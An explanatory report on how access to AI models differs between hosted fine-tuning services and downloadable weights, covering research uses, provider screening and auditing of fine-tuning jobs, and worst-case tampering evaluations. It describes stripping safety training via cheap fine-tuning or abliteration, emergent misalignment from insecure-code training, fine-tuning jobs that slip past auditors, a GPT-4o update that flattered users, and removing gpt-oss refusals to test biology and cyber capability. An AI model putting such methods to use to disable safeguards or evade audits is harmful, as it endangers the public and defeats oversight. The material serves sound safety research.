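A single scale of openness can mislead. Suppose one developer offers a model to the public through an API but lets only a few companies it has checked fine-tune it. Another lets ten universities download a model but forbids them to share it. Solaiman's and Brammer's levels rank the second release as more open because it involves a download, even though far fewer people can use the model. With separate grades for how many people can run a model and how many can change it, the first release would score high for running and low for changing, while the second would score low for both.

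### What researchers do with weights

The distinction matters more if people want weights for more than running models in private. In *The Use of Open Models in Research* (2025), Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University studied what scientists do with weights. They chose eight families of open-weight models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to Llama 3 in April 2024, and searched for papers that named them in the title or abstract. For each family, they reviewed up to 100 of the most cited papers.

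Of 516 different papers, 242 used a model in a way that required its weights. For comparison, Miller and colleagues reviewed 200 papers that mentioned closed models, mostly GPT-4 and Claude 3, and found that 135 had used one. They sorted everything the researchers did with models into eight uses, of which five need weights, two mostly need them and one doesn't. They didn't group the uses by whether they involve running or changing a model, but doing so is fairly easy.

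| Use | Share of papers that needed weights | Are weights necessary? | What it involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Not counted | No | Running the model |
| Hardware benchmarking | 1% | Yes | Mostly running the model, on chosen hardware |
| Examination | 27% | Mostly | Looking inside the model |
| Fine-tuning | 67% | Mostly | Changing the model |
| Compression | 27% | Yes | Changing the model, while keeping its performance if possible |
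| Other modification | 16% | Yes | Changing the model |
| Continued pretraining | 8% | Yes | Changing the model, with large amounts of general data |
| Combination | 8% | Yes | Joining models or parts of models |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers used a model in several ways. Most uses that depend on weights involve changing the model. In one paper, researchers in Singapore identified a few safety-critical layers in Llama 2 and Mistral models, then edited them to make the models resist jailbreaks. Restricting modification would therefore also restrict some research on safeguards. In another paper, from 2022, university researchers changed how GPT-2 handles long texts so that it needed less memory and computation. At least seven other papers in the sample used their method.

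A few uses need the weights but not permission to change them. To measure how fast a model runs on a phone, researchers have to load it onto the phone, because no provider of a closed model lets customers choose the hardware. Researchers can also examine a model without changing it, though some examine a model to see what fine-tuning has done to it.

Miller and colleagues put fine-tuning under "mostly" because some providers offer it as a service. In June 2025, OpenAI's service accepted up to 512 MB of data by default and let customers adjust only a few settings. Most of the fine-tuning papers in the sample needed more data, finer control or a method that the service didn't offer. This could change in either direction. While Miller and colleagues were working, OpenAI added new training methods to the service but also cut the data limit from 1 GB.

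People who only prompt a model still benefit from more access than an app provides. Miller and colleagues describe a group that tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on mathematics before the group had API access to GPT-4. On the website, the researchers couldn't find out exactly which version they were testing or adjust how random its answers were. Providers also retire old versions, after which nobody can repeat the experiments. Downloading a model avoids this problem because the copy stays the same for as long as someone keeps it.

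The sample can't show how much research in general depends on changing models. Miller and colleagues left out papers that only prompted an open-weight model, so the 67% for fine-tuning is a share of the work that needed weights. Among the papers on GPT-4 and Claude 3, every one that used a model prompted it, and the eight papers that fine-tuned an older closed model came from a separate search. Researchers without weights apparently do a great deal of work only by running models, though some might have done something else given the choice.

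### Whether people can use what is available

Solaiman and colleagues distinguish releasing a model from making it accessible in practice. To use a released model, people also need the money and hardware to run it (resourcing), an interface or the skill to work without one (technical usability), and a model that suits their purpose, for example by working in their language (utility).

Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, illustrates the first of these. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running it at its original precision with the longest prompts it accepts takes 12 H100 chips. At about $25,000 each, the chips cost about $300,000, not counting the servers. Storing the weights in 8 bits instead of 16 reduces this to eight chips and about $200,000. Full fine-tuning takes 3.25 TB of memory, which would fill at least 41 H100s, though training an adapter would need far less. Other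 companies host the model for people who can't afford the hardware, and Solaiman and colleagues give a price of $5 per million input tokens and $16 per million output tokens.

A closed model with a simple app may therefore reach more people than an open one. In the talk *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, Solaiman (2025) asked who in the audience had used a language model through a text box and who had hosted one themselves. Far fewer had hosted one. Easy access also helps malicious users. Solaiman mentions the attacker who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck on 1 January 2025 after using ChatGPT to help plan the attack, and attributes this to how easy the system is to use without technical skills.

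Cost and difficulty are unreliable safeguards. They hold back a poorly funded university at least as much as a well-funded criminal group, and both fall over time as models get smaller and hosting gets cheaper. Solaiman and colleagues give a plain "yes" for fine-tuning to all four models they compared: Llama 3.1, DeepSeek v3, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The first two are open-weight and the others are closed, so "yes" covers both unrestricted changes and whatever a provider's service allows.

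### Grading by user and purpose

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, base their tiers of access on who wants a model and what for, and propose that regulators or a standards body, rather than developers, run the scheme. Tier 1 is for learning and consists of deliberately limited models with open weights, which people may use anonymously. Tier 2 is for research and development. Its users may have to register and accept monitoring, with stricter conditions for more capable models. Tier 3 is for the most capable systems, which only approved organisations may use and nobody may download freely.

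A model's tier depends on its capability, how independently it acts, how serious the consequences could be in its field, and its declared use and safety record. Toh and Jain assign a tier for each of these four factors and use the highest. A tutoring program meant for Tier 1 would move to a higher tier if it could also act on its own for long periods.

They also express access as a single number, X, from 0 (none) to 1 (anyone can download the model anonymously). The highest permitted X falls as capability, independence or potential harm increases, and rises with demonstrated safety. Since X is one number, it can't represent a model that many people may run but few may change. In their comparison with open weights, they write only that modification "depends on tier".

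MAIAM is a proposal, and Toh and Jain present its curves as illustrations rather than measurements. They accept that weights leak and that some developers will publish them regardless, so they expect MAIAM to make the spread of the most capable models slower and more expensive, not to stop it. They also recognise that MAIAM would concentrate capability in fewer hands.

Modification does affect access under MAIAM through the safety record, which includes whether a model's safeguards survive fine-tuning meant to remove them. A model that fails gets the narrowest access its tier allows, or moves up a tier until there is better evidence. This rule makes sense for a model that people can download. If applied literally to a hosted model that users can't fine-tune, it would limit how many people could run the model because of changes none of them could make.

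## Hosted fine-tuning: changing a model without holding its weights

With hosted fine-tuning, the provider trains a model on the customer's examples and usually keeps the changed weights. The provider can therefore refuse a change, monitor how the customer uses the new model and shut the model off later.

### From a data file to a private model

The customer chooses a base model and collects examples of the behavior they want, usually prompts paired with good answers. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 examples. After uploading the examples in a file, the customer can adjust a few settings, such as the size of the adapter and the number of times training goes through the data. Google advises leaving these settings alone on the first attempt.

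The provider may then screen the data. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes this step for the GPT-4 generation of models on the Azure cloud service. A program checks the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If it finds anything above a severity threshold, the job fails, and Microsoft tells the customer which categories were found and doesn't charge for the job. Customers can't change the thresholds.

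Training comes next. In supervised fine-tuning, the provider trains an adapter, or sometimes the whole model, on the customer's answers. Reinforcement fine-tuning needs a grader instead of finished answers. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* gives the example of a model that answers questions about a fictional company's security policy with a verdict (yes, no or needs review) and an explanation. One grader awards 1 for the correct verdict and 0 otherwise, while a second language model scores the explanation from 0 to 1. The reward is

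0.5 × verdict + 0.5 × explanation,

so a correct verdict with a half-right explanation earns 0.75. The platform samples several answers to each prompt, scores them all and shifts the weights towards the ones that scored well. The customer sees the average reward rise or fall but never the weights.

Before releasing a fine-tuned model, Microsoft tests it by simulating conversations and counting harmful answers. A model that gives too many is "not deployable", and Microsoft keeps only this result, not the training data. Other providers' evaluations may measure something other than safety. Google's optional evaluation scores whatever the customer asks for, such as fluency.

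A model that passes goes to an endpoint, an address where the customer's programs can send it requests. For pay-per-use models, Microsoft reserves the fine-tuned version for that customer, who can delete it at any time but can't download it. According to its *Safety checks*, OpenAI checks all fine-tuned models in use, and an organisation that repeatedly breaks the rules can lose all access.

### What the providers offer in late 2026

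OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new customers on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July it cut off organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers won't be able to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Models they have already trained will work until OpenAI retires the base models, which is on 14 January 2027 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement, but by then customers won't be able to fine-tune it through the self-serve platform. They will have to get the behavior they want through prompts or fine-tune a model elsewhere.

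Microsoft offered its own hosted reinforcement fine-tuning as of May 2026. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists o4-mini, the only model OpenAI supported for that method.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers fine-tuning through a service called Bedrock. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists only one Anthropic model, a March 2024 version of Claude 3 Haiku, along with Amazon's own Nova and Titan models and seven of Meta's Llama models. For reinforcement fine-tuning, AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Nova 2 Lite and two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3 32B. A second Amazon service, SageMaker, added a dozen more open-weight models in March 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026).

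Google has the widest range of methods for a closed model. Google Cloud lets customers train Gemini on finished answers, on pairs of better and worse answers, or with up to 16 graders at once. Its sample code uses Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google Cloud also fine-tunes open-weight models such as Llama 3.1, either with LoRA or in full, as described in its *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*.

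Google may release a model in stages, letting customers run it before they can tune it. In *Allowlist request*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer could already run Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but found only the 2.5 models in the tuning menu. The customer understood that tuning was still in a restricted preview and asked to join it. This is only one customer's account.

Customers of Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines, write their own training program and run it on their own computers. The program sends the heavy computation to Tinker through four basic commands: generate answers, calculate gradients, update the weights and save. Thinking Machines' *Tinker* says the service trains LoRA adapters and that customers can download any version they have saved. It mentions no screening of the data or safety test of the result.

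| Provider | Models | Training methods | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (closing) | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini | Supervised, preference, reinforcement | Use through the API until the base model retires |
| Microsoft | GPT-4o, o4-mini and others | Supervised, reinforcement | A private deployment |
| Google | Gemini; open-weight models such as Llama 3.1 | Supervised, preference, reinforcement for Gemini | For Gemini, an endpoint in the customer's project |
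| Amazon | Nova, Titan, Claude 3 Haiku, many open-weight models | Supervised, preference, reinforcement, depending on the model | A custom model on Amazon's service |
| Thinking Machines | Open-weight models | Whatever the customer programs, using LoRA | Use through Tinker, or a download |

Once a customer has downloaded an adapter from Tinker, Thinking Machines can't shut it off. But refusing the download would protect very little, because the base models are public. All 22 models in Thinking Machines' *Model Lineup* in April 2026 were open-weight. Inkling, the company's own first model, is open-weight too. It became available on Hugging Face and Tinker at the same time in July, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

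Most models that customers can fine-tune are therefore either fairly old closed models or models that anyone can download. Gemini and Nova are the main exceptions. Customers can generally run the newest closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic but not fine-tune them.

### Safeguards lost by accident

A customer with no bad intentions can damage a model's safeguards. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models on ordinary public datasets. The datasets were Alpaca and Dolly, which contain general instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which is about images. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions across 11 categories, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

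| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | After one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's hosted service, where they could control only the number of passes through the training data, but this still weakened the model's safety. They suggest that the model may lose its safety training while learning something else, or that training it to be as helpful as possible may work against its tendency to refuse. With Llama, higher learning rates and smaller batches of examples generally weakened safety more.

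A provider can mix its own refusal examples into every customer's data, which it cannot do when people train the weights themselves. Qi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset. Adding 250 refusal examples reduced the rate of harmful responses from 31.8% to 21.8%, and adding 500 reduced it to 19.7%, but with 1,000 it was 22.1%. All of these rates are well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning.

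These models are now old, but the problem persists. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 saved versions of fine-tuned models, made from two base models and two datasets, to see how much a safety score depends on incidental choices, such as the random seed or the randomness in the model's answers. Fine-tuning made the scores both worse and less consistent, so a single test before deployment is an unreliable basis for passing or failing a model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) still lists the unintended loss of safeguards among the main accident risks of open-weight models.

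Forgetting may be partly avoidable. In research that Thinking Machines describes on its Tinker page, a group at MIT taught a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to use software tools. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 42.9% to 63.2% but lowered its average score on six older skills from 65.5% to 56.0%. Another method, in which the model learns from its own answers, guided by expert demonstrations, raised accuracy to 70.6% and left the average on the older skills almost unchanged at 65.4%. These benchmarks measured abilities, not refusals, so the method might not protect safeguards as well as it protects skills.

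### Narrow training and broad misbehavior

Fine-tuning can also change a model's character in ways that have no obvious connection to the training data. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models trained to write insecure code began to misbehave on subjects unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Training on bad advice in a single field can also cause it.

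In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used two of Betley's insecure-code datasets, one of which presents the code as educational material. Training on the ordinary version produced broad misbehavior but training on the educational version didn't, so exposure to faulty code can't be the whole explanation. Egler and colleagues describe the result of training on the ordinary version as an "evil model persona", meaning that the model seems to generalise from the bad code to the sort of character who would supply it.

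A provider that screens only the data can miss this. A customer might upload thousands of programs with security flaws because they never checked the code, and a filter for violent or hateful text would not flag the programs. The provider is more likely to notice the problem if it also questions the finished model on unrelated subjects, but it needs the right questions, because some models misbehave only in particular circumstances.

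### How many harmful jobs the checks catch

Automatic screening was poor in 2023, even for openly harmful data. Qi and colleagues ran 100 harmful instructions and their answers through three moderation tools, which flagged 4% to 17% of the instructions and 17% to 27% of the answers. The screening that OpenAI applied to fine-tuning jobs flagged none of them. GPT-4, with a detailed description of what to look for, gave all 100 examples the highest harmfulness score, so better screening was already possible.

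Some harmful datasets contain no individual example that looks harmful, so a filter that reads one example at a time can't catch them. Egler and colleagues tested an auditor that looks at the whole fine-tuning job. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, access to the training data and to the model before and after fine-tuning. The auditor could read examples, question both models, run tests and write code. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

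Egler and colleagues tested 13 fine-tuned GPT models, eight harmful and five benign. They chose harmful jobs that basic moderation misses, so the detection rates below don't apply to cruder attempts. With each set of tools, they audited every model 20 times, for a total of 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of benign ones. The provider has to choose the score at which to block a job, and a lower threshold catches more harmful jobs but also blocks more benign ones.

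| What the auditor could use | Harmful jobs caught at 1% false alarms | At 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the two models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| A standard set of harmful prompts | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| The data, questions, and tests adapted to the data | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All of these, plus summaries of the data and the ability to run code | 56.2% | 60.1% |

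An auditor that tested the finished model without seeing the data did badly because it didn't know what to look for. When another copy of the auditor reviewed ten separate audits before deciding, it caught 49.4% of harmful jobs with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools.

The false-alarm rate is uncertain because 1% is only one of the 100 audits of benign models, and all 100 concern the same five models. Egler and colleagues also used these audits to set the threshold, so it might work less well on new jobs. However, some of the alarms about benign models were partly justified. For instance, a model trained on Kashmiri occasionally answered harmful requests, though not very coherently.

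Even if the false-positive rate really were 1%, it would be a problem if few customers are malicious. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 jobs and ten are harmful. The auditor would catch five or six of the ten and also stop about 100 innocent jobs, or roughly 18 for every harmful job caught. The provider would have to review all the stopped jobs or turn away paying customers on weak evidence.

Customers already complain about unexplained rejections. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a user of OpenAI's forum says the service rejected data that was clean and within the rules. In another thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reports that a dataset that had passed earlier failed with the same settings. A reply says OpenAI had made an update to prevent this from happening again. We can't tell from such posts how common false alarms are, but they show that customers may learn little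 about why their data was rejected.

Egler and colleagues conclude that attackers could still often evade their auditor. Stronger models than Sonnet 4 now exist and might do better, but an auditor also has to process the material without refusing. Egler and colleagues passed over Claude Opus 4 because its safeguards made it refuse some of the material. They also didn't test monitoring after deployment, which might catch some of the jobs the auditor missed.

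### What the provider's control costs

Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, rightly argues that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. The risks are not equal, because a provider that misses a harmful fine-tuning job still hosts the resulting model and can stop any misuse it discovers.

Much of that control depends on looking at customers' data, which Qi and colleagues identify as a drawback for privacy and intellectual property. Providers would find this hard to avoid, since the auditor in Egler and colleagues' study did much better with the data than without it. To limit the exposure, Microsoft runs its checks in a private workspace in the customer's chosen region, and AWS promises that data for reinforcement fine-tuning stays within its own secure environment. A hospital that wants to fine-tune a hosted model on patient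 notes must still hand them over, but it could keep them in-house by training downloaded weights on its own machines.

Customers pay for training and then for using the tuned model, according to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*. Reinforcement jobs can cost so much that Microsoft automatically pauses them at $5,000. Thorough audits would add to the provider's costs, and Egler and colleagues say their audit needs to become cheaper.

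Fine-tuning can also save money. The investment firm Bridgewater used Tinker to train a Qwen model to pick out useful financial information. The model reached 84.66% accuracy, compared with 78.2% for GPT-5.5, and cost about one-fourteenth as much to run. But Qwen is open-weight, so Bridgewater could have trained it elsewhere if Tinker had become too expensive, whereas customers who fine-tune a closed model can't move it to a cheaper host.

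Of the people who use hosted fine-tuning, researchers give up the most. OpenAI's restrictions on data and methods made its service unsuitable for most of the fine-tuning studies in Miller and colleagues' sample. Tinker removes many of those restrictions, but only for models whose weights are already public. Researchers who work with a closed model also risk losing access to the service. Egler and colleagues made all 13 of their test models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and after 6 January 2027 other researchers won't be able to recreate those models through the self-serve platform to check the results.

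## Downloadable weights: why whoever can run the model can also change it

A developer who publishes a model's weights lets people both run and change it, because fine-tuning changes the same weights people need to run the model. People who download the weights can fine-tune them without the developer's help, whereas customers of a hosted model need the provider to accept their data, run the training and keep the result online.

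### What it costs to change a downloaded model

Training an adapter takes only modest extra hardware, even for a fairly large model. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with 116.8 billion parameters. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the file size as 60.8 GiB, or about 65 GB. The file is this small because OpenAI stored most of the weights at just over 4 bits each, and the model therefore fits on one chip with 80 GB of memory. Training all the weights at 16 bytes per parameter would take about 1,870 GB, or at least 24 such chips. Training an adapter with 1% as many parameters would take about 19 GB. If the original weights stayed compressed, the total would be about 84 GB, so two chips would be enough, with room for the intermediate results.

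Changing a model can also be inexpensive. Toh and Jain cite a 2023 experiment in which researchers used LoRA to undo the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing. *TamperBench* (2026), a collection of tests for how well models withstand such changes, covers another cheap method called abliteration, which edits the weights directly to suppress refusals.

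### The controls a developer loses

A company that hosts a model can intervene at any time. The table combines three lists of what changes when the weights are public, from *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), Toh and Jain, and Tse and colleagues.

| Control | Hosted model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and bans | The provider decides who may use the model and can shut out abusers | Anyone with the file can use it |
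| Monitoring | The provider can search its logs for misuse | The developer sees neither prompts nor answers |
| Rate limits | The provider caps each customer's use | Only the user's hardware limits use |
| Filters | The provider runs them on every request | The user decides whether to run any |
| Labels on AI-generated content | The provider can add a watermark to each output | The user can leave it out or remove it |
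| Patches | One update reaches every customer | Each user decides whether to install it |
| Withdrawal | The provider can switch the model off | Existing copies keep working |

Casper and colleagues think it is worthwhile for developers to publish filters alongside the weights for people who want them. Anyone else can run the model without the filters, which leaves the safety training inside the weights as the only safeguard.

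The loss of patches also affects honest users. Tse and colleagues point out that many applications may depend on a few base models, so a flaw in one of them spreads widely. A host can fix the flaw for everybody at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch.

When a developer releases a model's weights, the hardest loss to make up for is the ability to withdraw the model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, a downloadable model that OpenAI couldn't have recalled in the same way. Taking down the developer's download page makes a model harder to find, but existing copies still work and their owners can upload them elsewhere.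 A developer therefore can't undo a release of weights, though it can still release the weights of a closed model later.

### Why released weights need a worst-case test

These differences affect how a developer should judge whether a model is safe enough to release. Tse and colleagues explain that a provider can assess a hosted model with its refusal training, filters and monitoring in place. If the model contains dangerous knowledge but the safeguards reliably keep it from customers, the provider can reasonably count that as evidence that the model is safe to release. A developer releasing weights has to assume that somebody will remove the safeguards, and must assess what a skilled and well-funded person could then do with the model. Tse and colleagues conclude that open weights should count as dangerous at a lower level of measured capability than a hosted model.

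The more generous test for hosted models depends on the provider keeping control. It is less suitable if customers can fine-tune the model, and it fails if someone steals the weights.

Developers haven't always made this distinction. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) observe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the reports on earlier open-weight models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, estimated possible harm from how often the released version refused unsafe prompts. Refusal rates are useful for assessing harm from people who use the model as released, but they are little help in predicting what a determined attacker could do by changing it.

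### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues at the company took the role of an attacker. They assumed the attacker had machine-learning expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. Such an attacker could do a lot of further training on a finished model but couldn't build a comparable one from scratch.

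Wallace and colleagues started by removing the refusals from a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, using reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe prompts. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, while scores on general benchmarks held up. Next they trained separate versions for biology and cybersecurity. They trained the biology version to search the web as it reasoned, to answer specialist questions, and to spot mistakes in laboratory procedures, which was its weakest area in early tests. They trained the cybersecurity version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, where the solver has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI also tracks whether models can speed up AI research, but the researchers left this out because they thought gpt-oss was far from a dangerous level.

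The researchers compared the biology version with human experts, three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and a version of o3, a closed OpenAI model, that was trained not to refuse. The comparison with o3 mattered because OpenAI had already judged that model to be below "High" capability, which in biology means being able to give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

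| Biology test | Expert score | Trained gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | 20% | Better | Worse | About the same as all three |
| Multiple-choice questions on knowledge that experts rarely write down | 80% | Worse | Within about a point | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures | 54% | Worse | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
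| Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | Worse | Worse | Better than all three |

The expert scores were calculated in different ways. The 80% in the second row is the score for the answer that most experts chose, while a single expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%, which every model beat. The sources also disagree slightly about this row. Wallace and colleagues put the trained model one point ahead of o3, but the model card ranks o3 first, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) puts gpt-oss 1.2 points behind o3. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

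The first row is the best argument for testing this way. The released version of gpt-oss scored about 0% on those questions because it refused to answer them. With the refusals removed, the model did better than the experts. A developer who tested only the released version would have missed this ability.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to web browsing, so an attacker with a much smaller budget might get much of that improvement. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the trained model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

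Training made much less difference in cybersecurity, partly because the original model had never refused these tasks. The trained version did slightly better on professional-level challenges, but the gain was within the margin of error, and OpenAI reports that the trained version finished three percentage points behind o3. No model completed any of five simulated attacks on computer networks without help. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach, and practice on hacking puzzles did little to fix them.

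An attacker can also keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might expose someone attacking a live system, but would matter less to someone searching for flaws in a private copy of a program.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the trained versions didn't reach High capability in either field. Wallace and colleagues also considered marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do. They found that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available from open-weight models, without advancing them significantly. Both findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

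### How far to trust the result

Wallace and colleagues may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve, because they had fairly little training data, gave the model simple tools and didn't try restoring the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They probably overestimated how strong gpt-oss is relative to other open-weight models, because they didn't fine-tune those models or give most of them web access.

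METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR considered six of the 17 urgent and judged that OpenAI had fully dealt with five. The sixth was to publish clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't reveal them, even to METR. Readers of the study can therefore see how gpt-oss scored but not how close it came to the level that would have counted against release. METR also wasn't asked whether publishing the weights was a good idea.

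The result applies only to gpt-oss, and open-weight models have improved a great deal since. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well on a set of short cybersecurity tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) puts the overall gap in AISI's tests at four to seven months. A model released now still needs the same work, even though the August 2025 study was reassuring. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might reach High capability if progress continued.

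### Testing by tampering

OpenAI's study is a tampering test, in which evaluators change the model instead of only changing the prompts. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) makes the general case for these tests. An evaluator who only writes prompts learns the worst behaviour those prompts produced, and the true worst case could be much worse. No evaluator can try every prompt, because there are more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe. Che and colleagues compare their approach to structural engineering, where a building has to withstand several times its expected load.

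To see how much prompt-based testing misses, researchers used eight methods to make an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 forget hazardous biology. They then tried to restore the knowledge with five kinds of prompt-based attack and six that altered the weights or the model's internal calculations.

The original model answered 70% of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. The method that best removed the knowledge while preserving the model's other abilities lowered the score to 26%. The most successful prompt-based attack raised it only to 28%, so an evaluator who stopped there would have thought the knowledge was gone. Tampering raised it to 66%. Che and colleagues found that 16 steps of fine-tuning could undo leading methods for removing knowledge.

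Tampering tests may also help with hosted models. Models that were easy to tamper with also tended to be vulnerable to prompt-based attacks, and fine-tuning usually recovered more knowledge than any prompt did. A provider could therefore use fine-tuning to make a cautious estimate of how well its model would resist jailbreaks that haven't been invented yet. The tampering attacks also took less computation than the leading prompt-based ones. These results come from small models, though, and the biology scores only measure answers to multiple-choice questions.

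Even a tampering test doesn't reveal the most a model can be made to do, since a better-funded or more inventive team might get more out of the same weights. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The provider of a hosted model can correct a mistaken test result after launch, but a developer releasing open weights has to leave a margin for error beforehand.

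Few developers do the testing that open weights require. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four criteria for evaluations that account for the particular risks of open weights. They checked 37 open-weight model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

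### One team changes the model and everyone else runs it

So far the attacker has been a single person or team who changes a model and then uses it. In practice these can be different people. Tse and colleagues, from the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.ai, sort the people who might misuse an open-weight model into four types:

- Ordinary users don't change the weights. They rely on existing software and on jailbreaks that other people have published.
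- Skilled developers can train adapters or edit a model on one machine with public tools.
- Professional teams can fine-tune a whole model and build larger systems around it.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, money, computing power and private data comparable to those of a model's developer.

The attacker in OpenAI's study falls somewhere between the last two types. Zhang proposes describing attackers in more detail, using six attributes that include technical skill, knowledge of the field, money and how long they are prepared to work. Zhang complains that developers often leave these assumptions vague, which makes their test results hard to compare.

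Tse and colleagues' main point is that the four types don't act separately. A professional team can strip the safeguards from a model and publish the result, which ordinary users can then download and run, so the difficult work has to happen only once. If one of a thousand people with a model's weights publishes a derivative that answers every request, the other 999 can use it without changing the model themselves.

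Downloadable weights are a serious problem for any plan to let many people run a model but only a few change it. The plan might fail even if only one person in a thousand changes the model and publishes the result, because ordinary users can then run that version without needing modifiable access to the original. Publishing it can be easy, since an adapter may be a small file that users combine with weights they already have.

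Some of these derivatives come from established companies. For example, Wallace and colleagues mention an "uncensored" version of DeepSeek R1 that the search company Perplexity trained and published. Casper and colleagues report that other derivatives, made by modifying open-weight image models, have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material.

OpenAI's study covered only part of this chain of events. METR notes that it wasn't asked to consider an actor with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, and gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for its own research and then releases the new weights. Even if the start-up had no bad intentions, its model could be more dangerous than anything OpenAI tested, and an attacker could start from those weights.

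### How many derivatives there are

People commonly modify open weights. Public repositories such as Hugging Face hold millions of models, according to Toh and Jain, and a substantial share are versions of a fairly small number of base models. People made these versions by fine-tuning the base models, merging them with other models or compressing them to run on cheaper hardware. Most of these versions have ordinary purposes, such as supporting a language that the original developer neglected.

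Casper and colleagues count over 3 million downloads of gpt-oss-120b a month from Hugging Face alone, though one person or automated program can download the same files many times, so this is not a count of users. They also report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. These figures leave out derivatives that people keep on their own machines, which nobody can count.

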